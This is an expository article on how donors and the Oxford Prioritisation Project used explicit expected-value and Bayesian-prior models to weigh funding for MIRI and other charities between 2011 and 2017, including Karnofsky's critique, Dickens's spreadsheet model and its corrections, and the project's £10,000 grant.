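# Explicit expected-value models for AI safety funding and the Oxford Prioritisation Project

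## How donors estimated the value of AI safety work up to 2016

An explicit expected-value model is a written calculation that uses numerical assumptions about a charity to estimate how much good it does per pound or dollar. Donors use such models when they have a fixed sum to give and the candidates' work isn't directly comparable, as when one charity hands out bed nets and another does mathematics. AI safety, the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, is especially hard to value because nobody can observe a catastrophe that failed to happen or tell which charity averted it. Bed nets are easier to value because a donor can count them and, with a good trial, the deaths they prevent.

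In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a nonprofit with a budget of about $2 million a year. Its staff did research in computer science and mathematics meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI. In 2017 the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group of Oxford students, built numerical models of MIRI and three other charities to decide where to give £10,000, according to *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* by the group's organisers, Sittler and Jacob L.

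A donor estimating the value of MIRI's work could draw on its own progress reports. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) described "steady gains" in the theory of logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check, and predicted "modest progress" on its newer machine learning agenda. A specialist could dispute those descriptions, but a donor could not convert either one into a change in the chance of disaster.

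### Expected values, priors and ranges

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 5 lives. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A single donation changes this risk very little and the values at stake are enormous, so the donation's expected value depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

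A prior is a belief about how effective charities tend to be, held before looking at the estimate for a particular one. The posterior combines the prior with that estimate, weighting each by its reliability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated this in GiveWell's 2011 *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* with a website that averaged each beer's real reviews with ten imaginary ones at the average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70, because its real reviews far outweigh the ten imaginary ones.

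Estimates of a charity's effect tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, suits such estimates. If a donor is 90% sure that a figure lies between 10 and 1,000, a log-normal distribution gives a median of 100 but an average of about 266, because the few very high values pull the average up. An expected value is an average, so it depends heavily on the upper tail.

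Combining several ranges by hand is impractical. Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells hold ranges instead of single numbers, combines them by random sampling. If one cell holds "4 to 6 researchers" and another "$100,000 to $300,000 each", the program draws a value from each range and multiplies the two. It repeats this thousands of times, and the resulting products show how likely different totals are.

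### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky's essay argued against what he called "explicit expected-value" decision-making, in which donors multiply several rough estimates and treat the result as the value of a donation, reasoning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Some of these donors had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

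He began with informal objections, which he trusted more than the mathematics that followed. If a donor can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that the same $1,000 would save two lives through medical research, the method ranks the research higher. It gives no credit for investigating a claim, and it gives charities a reason to advertise a high theoretical figure and disclose nothing that might lower it.

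The formal argument starts from a prior. Suppose that the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that one particular donation is worth X, by a method so rough that the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of X too. Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out for GiveWell what Bayes's rule implies in such cases: the posterior mean is the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The prior therefore has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X²:

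adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

An estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.4, one of 10 to about 0.1, and one of 100 to about 0.01. The adjusted value peaks at 0.5, for an estimate of 1, and falls as the estimate rises further.

Karnofsky applied his formula to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people. A cautious donor might multiply the claimed harm by 0.0001 to allow for a 99.99% chance that the story is false, but the stranger can offset this by naming a bigger number. In Karnofsky's formula, the discount grows faster than the claim, so a bigger number does not help the stranger. He concluded that in charity models generally, ad hoc reductions to 10% or 1% of the original figure may look conservative and still be far too small.

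Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in the first comment below the essay. In some of Karnofsky's charts the prior and the estimate barely overlapped, and Yudkowsky thought that anyone in that position should conclude that one of them was wrong, not settle on a value in between. He agreed with Karnofsky on part of the practical question, and had told colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts. He said his own case for AI safety rested on a large probability that smarter-than-human AI would transform the world and a fair chance of doing something about it. A donor who accepts that view has little need of the formula, but Karnofsky's problem remains for a donor who thinks MIRI's chance of success is tiny.

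Other critics objected to the shape of the prior. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0, which amounts to ruling out extraordinarily good charities in advance. Karnofsky had remarked that the analysis carries over to log-normal distributions if one applies it to the logarithms. That is correct, but the donor wants the average of the value itself, which behaves differently. An error proportional to the estimate has a constant size on a logarithmic scale. If the median charity has a value of 1, and the prior and the estimate are each uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, then an estimate of X gives an adjusted average of roughly 1.28 × √X. An estimate of 10 becomes about 4 and an estimate of 10,000 becomes about 128, so the larger estimate still ranks higher despite the severe discount.

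So the conclusion that extravagant estimates are nearly worthless depends on which of two curves is chosen, and no data on charities existed to settle the choice. An estimate might also be discounted twice, if whoever made it had already lowered it for seeming too good to be true. Karnofsky later agreed with critics that the adjustment does not by itself rule out charities working on existential risk, since a vast possible gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one.

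These objections weaken his advice to donors less than they weaken the formula. He doubted that anyone could write down a sound prior for charities, because nobody could say whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all altruistic spending. He preferred to present an intuition openly as an intuition and let others argue with it. He acknowledged that relying on intuition can become an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily than an intuition.

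### The value of one more researcher

In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, tried the opposite course. It put a calculator on its website with which visitors could estimate the probability that one more person joining the AI safety field would avert an existential catastrophe. Few people have any intuition about that probability. The calculator broke it into inputs that its makers thought easier to judge:

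- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that others will do;
- the size of the safety research community by the time such systems arrive;
- the share of the bad scenarios that a community twice that size would avert.

Estimating the value of one additional person from the value of a doubling relies on an argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the effort it requires could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Going from 10 researchers to 20 is then about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the resources, and the value of one additional unit is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total that the problem will receive.

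The calculator computed its answer from inputs that each visitor supplied. In an invented example, the risk is 5%, the community has 1,000 members, and doubling the community averts a tenth of the bad scenarios. Doubling it therefore lowers the risk by half a percentage point. With logarithmic returns, the next researcher lowers the risk by about 1.44 × 0.005 ÷ 1,000, or roughly 7 in a million.

The calculator's makers suggested judging whether such a number is large by comparing it with one person's share of influence over the future. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future. If a career in AI safety has much less than a 1-in-10-billion chance of averting catastrophe, a person can probably use their share of that influence better elsewhere. This test is more modest than multiplying the number by all the people who might ever live,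 which would make almost any probability look worthwhile. It is still lenient. The invented researcher above exceeds the threshold by a factor of about 70,000, and would still pass if a doubling were a thousand times less effective. The test is therefore useful for ruling out hopeless options, but not for ranking plausible ones.

To get a figure per dollar, a donor divides the reduction in risk from one researcher by the cost of that researcher, including salary, offices and administration. At $1 million per researcher, a reduction of 7 in a million becomes 7 in a trillion per dollar, and a gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by about 7 in 100 million. The cost should cover a whole career because the calculator dealt with joining the field. Dividing a career's benefit by one year's salary would inflate the result many times over.

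The method's creators called it crude and expected its answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. One early user complained that it replaced one baffling question with two others. Another pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so each person's work may matter more now than at the end, when the field is large. The creators guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten. They also left out research that steers the whole field, which is much of what MIRI hoped to do.

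Cotton-Barratt's report illustrates how much informed people differed on such inputs. It compares the value of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with that of work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that. To do this, it multiplies three ratios: how likely the early scenario is relative to the later one, how relevant present work is to the early scenario relative to the later one, and how much more work the later problem will eventually attract. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which make work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. Multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

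GiveWell staff had the same difficulty with a simplified model of AI and extinction risk. The model was based on a survey from a 2008 conference, and its result was highly sensitive to quantities that are hard to estimate. The Global Priorities Project planned a fuller model of the value of extra resources in AI safety and made estimating the inputs a major part of the work. Later estimates kept the calculator's logarithmic assumption. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* used it to estimate that one additional career would avert 49 millionths of existential risk, and *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* assumes that each doubling of staff cuts risk by 7%.

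### Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was by then executive director, was the largest funder to examine MIRI in these years. It relied on judgment, weighing considerations without computing a result from stated numbers. In 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite its "strong reservations" about the research. It had already made AI risk a major priority after rating the cause on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and it described that choice too as a "bet".

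For the investigation, MIRI submitted five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers, including Amodei, reviewed the four results that had been written up. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper on proof-checking software. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

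It is less clear how much a poor review should count against MIRI. Before the reviews, MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews should have moved a prior only a little. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress, and it gave its own uncertainty as a reason to fund MIRI. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was qualified to assess its work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

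Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its designers intend, as early as 2001. It had helped other researchers and organisations get started, and a grant might bring more people and more varied ideas into a small field. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the staff time it had spent on the review. MIRI's limited contact with academia counted against the grant, as did its way of communicating, which Open Philanthropy thought had put off mainstream AI researchers.

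Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, at $250,000 to $375,000 a year each. A per-dollar model needs both that cost and an estimate of how much risk an extra researcher would remove, but Open Philanthropy's stated reasons don't include the second. It chose $500,000 as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", close to what it expected to offer stronger academic groups. Renewal after two years would probably require a clearer case for the research, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit.

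Smaller donors decided with far less information. In its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI collected $589,248 from 251 people, an average of about $2,350. This was $160,000 short of its target, but later gifts closed the gap. MIRI referred undecided donors to endorsements by Nick Beckstead, who had led the Open Philanthropy investigation, and by Dewey and Cotton-Barratt.

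## Michael Dickens's cause-selection model of 2016

In 2015 Michael Dickens, a small donor, adjusted published cost-effectiveness estimates by intuition. The estimates made an animal charity look at least ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. He reduced this to twice because the evidence was weak, but he had no strong reason for choosing two. In May 2016 he published *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016), an essay and a spreadsheet that made such adjustments by a fixed rule. It was part of a four-post series, *Quantitative Models for Cause Selection*. Dickens agreed with Karnofsky that donors should trust rough estimates less than solid ones, but he wanted to calculate how much less.

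### From a range to a posterior

The user enters each input as an 80% credence interval, a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The spreadsheet turns each range into a log-normal distribution. For a range of 200 to 10,000, the median is about 1,400, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is about 0.66 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.6. Spreads accumulate when the spreadsheet multiplies inputs, so a long chain of guesses gives a very uncertain estimate.

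Dickens measured value in units of the direct effects of giving one dollar to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. His basic prior was a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 and a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude. This means he expected half of the projects a donor might be tempted to support to be better than GiveDirectly, and about 95% to have between a tenth and ten times its value.

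Bayes's theorem then gives a posterior for each charity, and the donor gives to the one whose posterior has the highest average. With a prior median of 1, a prior spread of σ and an estimate with a spread of s, the rule for the posterior median is short:

log(posterior median) = log(estimate) × σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

Two invented charities illustrate the formula. The first has an estimate of 1,000,000 with a spread of 1.7, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of 50. The fraction in the formula is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.89), or about 0.08. The estimate's six orders of magnitude shrink to 0.48, and the posterior median is about 3. The second charity has an estimate of only 10,000, but its spread is 0.5. Its fraction is one half, so its four orders of magnitude shrink to two, and its posterior median is 100. Dickens ranked charities by their posterior averages, which are about 5.5 and 139, so the second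 charity ranks higher even though its estimate is a hundred times smaller.

A more precise estimate therefore helps a speculative charity more than a higher one does. If the first charity's estimate rises tenfold, its posterior median goes from 3.0 to 3.6, whereas if its spread falls from 1.7 to 1, the median rises to about 16.

The prior's own spread matters just as much, and Dickens had no good data for setting it. The Disease Control Priorities Project had published too few cost-effectiveness figures, and they covered only global health. In *On Priors* (Dickens, 2016), he instead fitted the spread to a comparison he felt able to judge. GiveWell rated the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, as 11 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. Dickens thought 6 to 8 times was about right after allowing for the weaker evidence, and a prior spread of 0.5 gives 5.8. He conceded that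 choosing a prior by its results "begs the question a bit".

Fitting the prior to bed nets gives little guidance for AI safety, where the choice of prior made an enormous difference. Dickens began with an estimate of 10⁴⁰ units and a spread of 2. A log-normal prior with a spread of 0.5 reduced this to 225, but a spread of 1 reduced it only to 100 million. With a Pareto prior, which has a much fatter upper tail, the result was still about 9 × 10¹⁶ at the most sceptical setting he tried. Dickens preferred the log-normal prior partly because he could not believe that a dollar for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion given to GiveDirectly. He considered the evidence for either distribution weak.

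### The estimate for AI safety research

Dickens took the structure of his AI safety estimate from the Global Priorities Project's calculator. He then multiplied the reduction in risk by the value of the far future and divided by the cost of a researcher. His first-pass inputs were:

- a 10% chance of extinction, up from the 5% median in a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, because he thought people were usually too optimistic;
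- 200 to 10,000 safety researchers by the time advanced AI arrives, compared with roughly two dozen working full time in 2016;
- 0.5 to 3 researchers gained for each one hired, since a recruit may displace somebody or attract others;
- 10% to 70% of bad scenarios averted by a doubling, a rough average of his own guess and an offhand one from Daniel Filan, whom he had asked;
- $70,000 to $150,000 per researcher.

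Before the last two steps, these inputs give a median reduction in extinction risk of about 23 in a million per researcher, with a spread of 0.94 orders of magnitude.

Dickens checked the figure with a second estimate, based on the total work needed to make AI safe. He guessed that this would take between a million and a billion hours and that a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, which gives about 6 in a million, with a spread of 1.27. He found the similarity reassuring, but both estimates use the same 10% and depend on his own guesses about the difficulty of the problem. The first estimate also covers a whole career and the second only a year of work, yet Dickens divided both by what looks like a year's pay.

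The value of the far future is far larger than the other inputs. One of Dickens's early ranges for it was 4 × 10⁴⁵ to 6 × 10⁵¹ years of healthy life. He estimated this value by listing possible futures and giving each a probability and a value. He gave a 20% chance to civilisation staying on Earth, 40% to it filling the universe with biological life, 5% to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and 1% to its opposite, "dolorium".

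These assumptions also affect animal advocacy, because people who learn to care about farmed animals might pass that concern on to whoever shapes the future. In an early version of the model, which counted only good outcomes, AI safety ranked above animal advocacy. The order reversed when Dickens added bad outcomes and a fuller account of what changing people's values might achieve.

### Results and sensitivity

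With Dickens's best guesses as inputs, animal advocacy came out about 20,000 times as good as GiveDirectly's direct effects, and AI safety research about 10,000 times as good. Before the adjustment, AI safety had been ahead of animal advocacy by a factor of about 100. It lost that lead because its estimate was much less certain.

Dickens's choice of priors raised those scores. He had set the prior median at 10 units for animal advocacy and 100 for effects on the far future, reasoning that powerful people neglect animals and future beings, which should make both easier to help. When he set every prior median to 1, the scores fell to 240 and 119. Both fell by a factor of about 84, nearly as much as the hundredfold cut in the far-future prior. By contrast, he told a reader that raising the value of the future from 10⁵⁴ to 10⁵⁵ would hardly matter, because "the prior does a lot of work".

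Dickens also counted GiveDirectly's long-run effects, which he estimated at about 1,000 times its direct effects. On those figures, AI safety research is only about ten times as good as GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how far the result moves. Dickens reported several such tests of the order between animal advocacy and AI safety:

| Change | Which ranks higher |
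|---|---|
| Animal advocacy does not make hedonium more likely | AI safety, by about 3 to 1 |
| Hedonium is not a good outcome | AI safety, by about 2 to 1 |
| Much more uncertainty about whether animal advocacy changes values in the far future | AI safety |
| Spread of the work needed for safe AI cut from 1.7 to about 1 | AI safety |
| Prior spread raised to 3 orders of magnitude | AI safety |
| Spread of the work needed cut only moderately | Animal advocacy |
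| Chicken suffering counted at 1/100 of human suffering, and other animals' discounted further | Animal advocacy |
| Prior median or spread changed within limits Dickens found plausible | Animal advocacy |

Dickens wrote that changing the prior did not alter the order, but also that giving the prior a spread of 3 did. These statements are compatible only if the first does not cover values he considered absurd, and he did call 3 "way too big".

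A two-to-one lead is slight when a view about hedonium can overturn it, and research into charities cannot settle whether hedonium is good. An online reference entry, *a bayesian model for focus area selection*, omitted the caveats and said he had concluded that vegan advocacy had the largest effects, both directly and in the long term.

The model was more stable on questions closer to the evidence. Dickens compared the direct effects of malaria nets with those of campaigns to free hens from cages, initially counting a hen's day of suffering as a third of a person's. He had to lower that to 1/10,000 before nets came out ahead. With a more sceptical prior median of 0.1, the threshold was about 1/2,000. A donor who disagrees with him about chickens can see how much they would have to disagree to change the decision.

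### Two sets of corrections

In the May version, "AI-targeted values spreading", which meant persuading AI researchers to care about animals, ranked first at about 100,000 units, ahead of both animal advocacy and AI safety. Dickens wrote that his next large donation might go to an organisation doing something similar. On 6 June he added a correction, explaining that a simple arithmetic error had put the unadjusted estimate out by several orders of magnitude. With the error fixed, values spreading ranked slightly below AI safety research. Dickens returned to nearly the same question ten years later in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026). The result was close, and changing a single input could reverse it.

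The Bayesian adjustment had also hidden the mistake by shrinking an error of several orders of magnitude in the estimate to a roughly tenfold error in the result. A score of 100,000 did not look absurd beside scores of 10,000 and 20,000. One reader had warned that putting priors into the spreadsheet made it more complicated and such mistakes more likely.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who also advised Open Philanthropy and had once worked at MIRI, went through the inputs the day after publication. He pointed out that probabilities of 5% for hedonium and 1% for dolorium implied that people were a fifth as likely to aim for the worst possible world as for the best. About an hour later, Dickens replied that the ratio was probably too high and that he had changed it from 1/5 to 1/50. He kept some chance of dolorium because a malevolent AI might produce it.

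Shulman also pointed out a contradiction in how Dickens valued hedonium, matter arranged to produce happiness as efficiently as possible. Dickens had valued hedonium using as much energy as a human brain at only 25,000 times an insect, but by Shulman's count of neurons the ratio should be about a million. On those numbers, a crowd of insects would produce more happiness than the hedonium. Dickens agreed that this was "pretty clearly a mistake". He also gave way on his 40% chance of a civilisation that spreads across galaxies and makes no appreciable use of machine intelligence. Another reader thought his chance of death from AI was too low, and Dickens discovered that he had never entered the more pessimistic figure he had meant to use.

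Mistakes like these would be hard to find in an overall judgment, but in a spreadsheet Shulman could name the cell, explain what was wrong with it and suggest a better number. When he criticised Dickens's work again in November, he began by crediting Dickens with making his reasoning easier to check. But the corrections also show how many errors one careful person can make in a spreadsheet, and how much catching them depends on somebody with Shulman's knowledge choosing to read it. The published ranking had the wrong winner for nearly three weeks, and the correction in June would have come too late to help a donor who acted on it in May.

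### Shulman's objection to the prior

Shulman's deeper objection was to the prior itself, and Dickens never resolved it. In November 2016 Shulman tested the web version of the model on the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to animal products. One input, the number of people who would switch to cultured meat, ranged from 500 million to 2 billion. A higher upper end means the charity could do more good, but raising it to 6 billion lowered the charity's score for direct effects from 9,375 to 1,855.

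The shrinkage formula explains why. In another invented case, a charity's estimate runs from 100 to 10,000 units, and Dickens's basic prior gives a posterior median of about 7.5. If new evidence raises the upper end to 1,000,000 and leaves the lower end unchanged, the estimate's median rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but its spread doubles on a log scale and the posterior median drops to about 2.4. Dickens replied that a wider range does make an overestimate more likely, though he allowed that the model might exaggerate the effect. His defence works when the range widens because the method was careless, but not when the donor has learned that the best case is better than previously thought.

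Shulman's second example was an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Suppose astronomers show convincingly that $100 million would pay for a system to detect and deflect one. Saving civilisation would be enormously valuable, so a donor using Dickens's prior must conclude that the system almost certainly won't work. If something else were about to destroy humanity, the same donor could believe the astronomers, because stopping the asteroid would be less valuable. But whether the system works should not depend on how long civilisation would last afterwards.

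He advised Dickens to estimate a project's chance of success from the record of similar research or startups, to value the future separately, and to focus on comparing projects, since the size of the future mostly cancels out. He also recommended several independent analyses by different people. Dickens accepted that the treatment of the far future was "a big problem" and said that he did not really rely on that part of the results. Dickens was unwilling to take the raw estimates at face value, because people have often overestimated what charities achieve.

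In April, before the full model appeared, Shulman had made the related point that a fixed prior cannot take account of evidence that its shape is wrong. He proposed mixing several distributions and updating their weights as evidence came in. Dickens replied that even a 10% weight on a Pareto distribution would give much more credence to very high estimates. He could not answer Shulman's objection by changing one cell, as he could correct a wrong ratio, and in November he was still using a model with the same weakness.

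### The donation

Dickens announced his decision in *Where I Am Donating in 2016* (Dickens, 2016). He planned to give $20,000 to the Good Food Institute, and another donor intended to add about $45,000. A year earlier he had leaned towards AI safety as the most important cause. This time he chose animal advocacy at the outset and compared charities only within that field, though he still saw good reasons to prefer work on existential risk.

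Dickens's model supported his choice of charity, but he did not rely on it alone. The Good Food Institute scored higher than vegetarian outreach on direct effects and lower on long-run effects. Dickens said this made no sense, because his assumptions closely tied an intervention's long-run effects to its short-run ones. He trusted the direct result and disregarded the long-run one. He also considered factors outside the model, including how well each charity could use more money and how much donors might learn from its work. He spent roughly 40 hours on the decision, including about 5 building quantitative models and 10 talking to the charities. He admitted that he had made up many of the inputs, but thought this was still better than making up the decision without a model.

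He spent little time on organisations working to prevent global catastrophes. If he had funded one, Dickens wrote, it would probably have been MIRI.

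## The Oxford Prioritisation Project's models and grant, 2017

Dickens had built his model alone, whereas the Oxford Prioritisation Project gave a similar task to nine volunteers between January and May 2017. The £10,000 for the grant came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Tom Sittler directed the project, and Jacob Lagerros, who appears in its review as Jacob L, was the secretary. Cotton-Barratt could veto the grant, in case the team chose an obviously poor charity.

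Sittler wanted the team to produce what he called "weighing" arguments, in which the reasons already known are each given a size and combined into an overall view. A "considerations" argument instead gives a new reason to shift one's view, such as that few people work on AI safety. Sittler and Lagerros thought that people in effective altruism did too little weighing, partly because it involves more questionable judgement calls and less novelty. They hoped that having real money to give away would force the team to do it. Max Dalton, who helped the project, was less sure that weighing was so valuable. He pointed out that people mostly do it when choosing between two good options, so a better answer makes less difference.

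### The first rankings

The project considered early on whether a small donor should look for a purchase costing exactly £10,000. If a charity can buy something useful only once it has the full price, a gift of £10,000 might do five or ten times as much good as one of £5,000. Sittler, Sietzy and Lagerros decided against looking for such purchases in *Should the Oxford Prioritisation Project look for lego bricks?*, mainly because charities can save. A charity that saves £2,000 a year needs five years to afford a £10,000 purchase. A gift of £2,000 cuts the wait to four years and a gift of £6,000 cuts it to two, so each pound brings the purchase forward by the same amount.

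Konstantin Sietzy thought that charities often find it hard to save, because managers dislike cutting programmes and savings tempt them to hire. But the team lacked the detailed knowledge of a charity's finances needed to find a gap of the right size. This conclusion also suited the later models, because if the good done rises smoothly with the size of a gift, a donor can choose between charities by comparing the good done per pound.

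In mid-February each member submitted a ranking of charities. They then had four days to read each other's reasons before a trial decision on 19 February. The vote was a three-way tie between MIRI, the Against Malaria Foundation and the Good Food Institute. Three members had not written a defence of their first choice. Without their votes, MIRI tied with StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa through group therapy.

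Members' views barely changed after they read each other's reasons. Sittler reported in *Oxford Prioritisation Project* that nobody had changed their view in the four days, although he also recorded that Sietzy put MIRI first for the trial decision and soon went back to StrongMinds. The team had hardly discussed MIRI or the Good Food Institute in full meetings, so Sittler suspected that members were deferring to the most confident people in the group. When he asked what would change their minds, they often named evidence that they never expected to see, or that would only move them to another charity in the same field.

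Sittler's remedy was an exercise that members did without the internet or old notes. They compared their first choice with their highest-ranked charity from a different field and gave a probability that they had the order right. They then chose a measure of their favourite charity's impact and built a very simple model of it. Sittler used numbers because people have to make a vague belief definite before they can calculate with it.

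Sittler and Lagerros had deliberately admitted some people with little experience, hoping to train them, but made barely any progress. From about halfway through the project, they spent most of their effort on keeping the team together, and by the end four of the nine members had dropped out. They gave up the plan for the whole team to draw up a shortlist systematically and chose four charities themselves, based on their intuitions about impact and how much they expected to learn from modelling each charity.

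The Good Food Institute was on that shortlist at first. *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision* explains that the team found its impact too hard to understand and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. A reader called this measurability bias, which is a fair complaint because a charity can be hard to model and still do a great deal of good. The Against Malaria Foundation, which had also tied for first in February, did not make the final four either.

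### The four models

The team built its models in the last few weeks and settled the final inputs in a session of about six hours. It published the models for comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers challenged individual inputs in each one.

*A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* used a Beta(10, 45) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, for the chance that MIRI would solve its research agenda. Its mean is 10 ÷ 55, or about 18%, and about 90% of the probability lies between 10% and 27%. The post also gave a figure of 1% a year, described as "pretty made up". That comes to about 18% over 20 years, so the two figures are at least compatible. But a range of 10% to 27% is narrow for something that nobody knew how to estimate.

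One reader thought that a chance of one in a million was at least as plausible as 18%. Mathematicians had taken about a century to solve the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in topology, and the reader expected MIRI's problems to be harder and its small team to be cut off from academia. A defender of the model replied that researchers solve the questions they set themselves far more often than one time in a million. That is a reasonable objection to the reader's figure, but it gives little support to 18% in particular, since it is also consistent with 1%. The reader also disliked the lopsided shape of the model's beta distribution, but a symmetrical one always has a mean of 50%, which would have nearly tripled MIRI's estimated chance of success.

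Even if MIRI solved the agenda, someone would still have to use the solution. The same sceptic doubted that MIRI could get a safe design adopted before large companies or governments built something else. Another reader asked whether "adopted" included passing a key insight to Google, which would be much easier than building the whole system. The answer could change the estimate considerably, even if MIRI's mathematics stayed the same.

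80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The team measured 80,000 Hours' impact in new pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income. 80,000 Hours gave each career change a score, and the team treated a score of 1 as worth about one pledge. The team then used the number of career changes, their scores and the value of a pledge to calculate the good done for a given cost.

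A score of 10 could go to a student who planned to become a major advocate of effective causes. One reader calculated that the model valued such a change at more than $500,000, after allowing for what would have happened anyway, and found this hard to believe. 80,000 Hours replied that the average matters and that a few exceptional people can raise it a great deal. It suggested that the Global Priorities Project might have done as much good as $100 million given to the Against Malaria Foundation. One such success would justify an average of $500,000 across 200 people even if the other 199 achieved nothing. The reader answered that the team should then have estimated the exceptional cases directly, and 80,000 Hours agreed that this was the main way it thought about its own impact.

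For Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), the team counted only the benefit of moving donations from one top animal charity to a better one. This left out people who started giving to animal charities because of ACE's advice and the value of the research ACE funded.

Modelling StrongMinds was closer to ordinary health economics. The team found an existing cost-effectiveness model, asked its author for a newer version, and wanted to know which inputs came from the charity and which were estimates. Such a model multiplies the number of people treated by the improvement in their depression and a weight for how bad depression is. If a year with severe depression is worth 0.35 of a healthy year, preventing it gains 0.65 of a healthy year.

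Even here, the moral input was open to dispute. A reader of the earlier model asked what it would mean to treat severe depression as ten times worse. It could mean raising the loss for a depressed year from 0.65 to 6.5, which would make that year far worse than no life at all and multiply the benefit of treatment by ten. It could also mean cutting the value of the year from 0.35 to 0.035, which would raise the benefit by only about half.

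### The ranking and the prior

80,000 Hours ranked first, followed by MIRI, Animal Charity Evaluators and StrongMinds. The estimates for the four differed by a factor of about 100. The team gave the £10,000 to 80,000 Hours. Six members had each defended a first choice in February, and none of them had chosen 80,000 Hours.

The team compared the four charities using what it called an aggregation model, which applied a Bayesian prior. One reader thought the prior was why MIRI, whose estimate was very uncertain, had not come first, and found this strange. The reader argued that someone who has only considered bed nets and then hears the case for preventing extinction should suspect that they have been looking in the wrong field, yet the prior largely cancels out that case. This resembles Shulman's asteroid objection to Dickens.

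The prior also made it important to get the uncertainty about 80,000 Hours right. The team had given a career change the same average value and spread as a pledge. Career changes vary much more than that, because some people go into work with a small chance of a very large effect. A commenter from 80,000 Hours agreed that the spread should have been larger.

With Dickens's basic prior, for example, an estimate of 1,000 units gives a posterior median of about 32 if the estimate's spread is 0.5 orders of magnitude, but about 4 if the spread is 1 order of magnitude. Understating the uncertainty about one charity therefore gives that charity an advantage, and in this case that charity won.

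The member who had written the 80,000 Hours model admitted that the team should have modelled this variety. They still expected 80,000 Hours to stay ahead of MIRI, because some of the people it advised would choose global health, where results are more certain and the prior "probably" lowered estimates less. But many of the highest-scoring career changes were into work on existential risk. The team counted the value of the far future directly for MIRI but used pledges as a proxy for it at 80,000 Hours, so it ranked the top two organisations using different kinds of calculation.

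### The size of the far future

A reader who had built their own charity model raised the most damaging objection to the MIRI figure. The team had assumed that the far future would contain about 10¹⁷ person-years, and the reader could find no justification for this number. The reader asked what would happen if the true number were 10¹¹ or 10⁵⁰, and said the team should have tested which inputs mattered most and broken up any that mattered too much.

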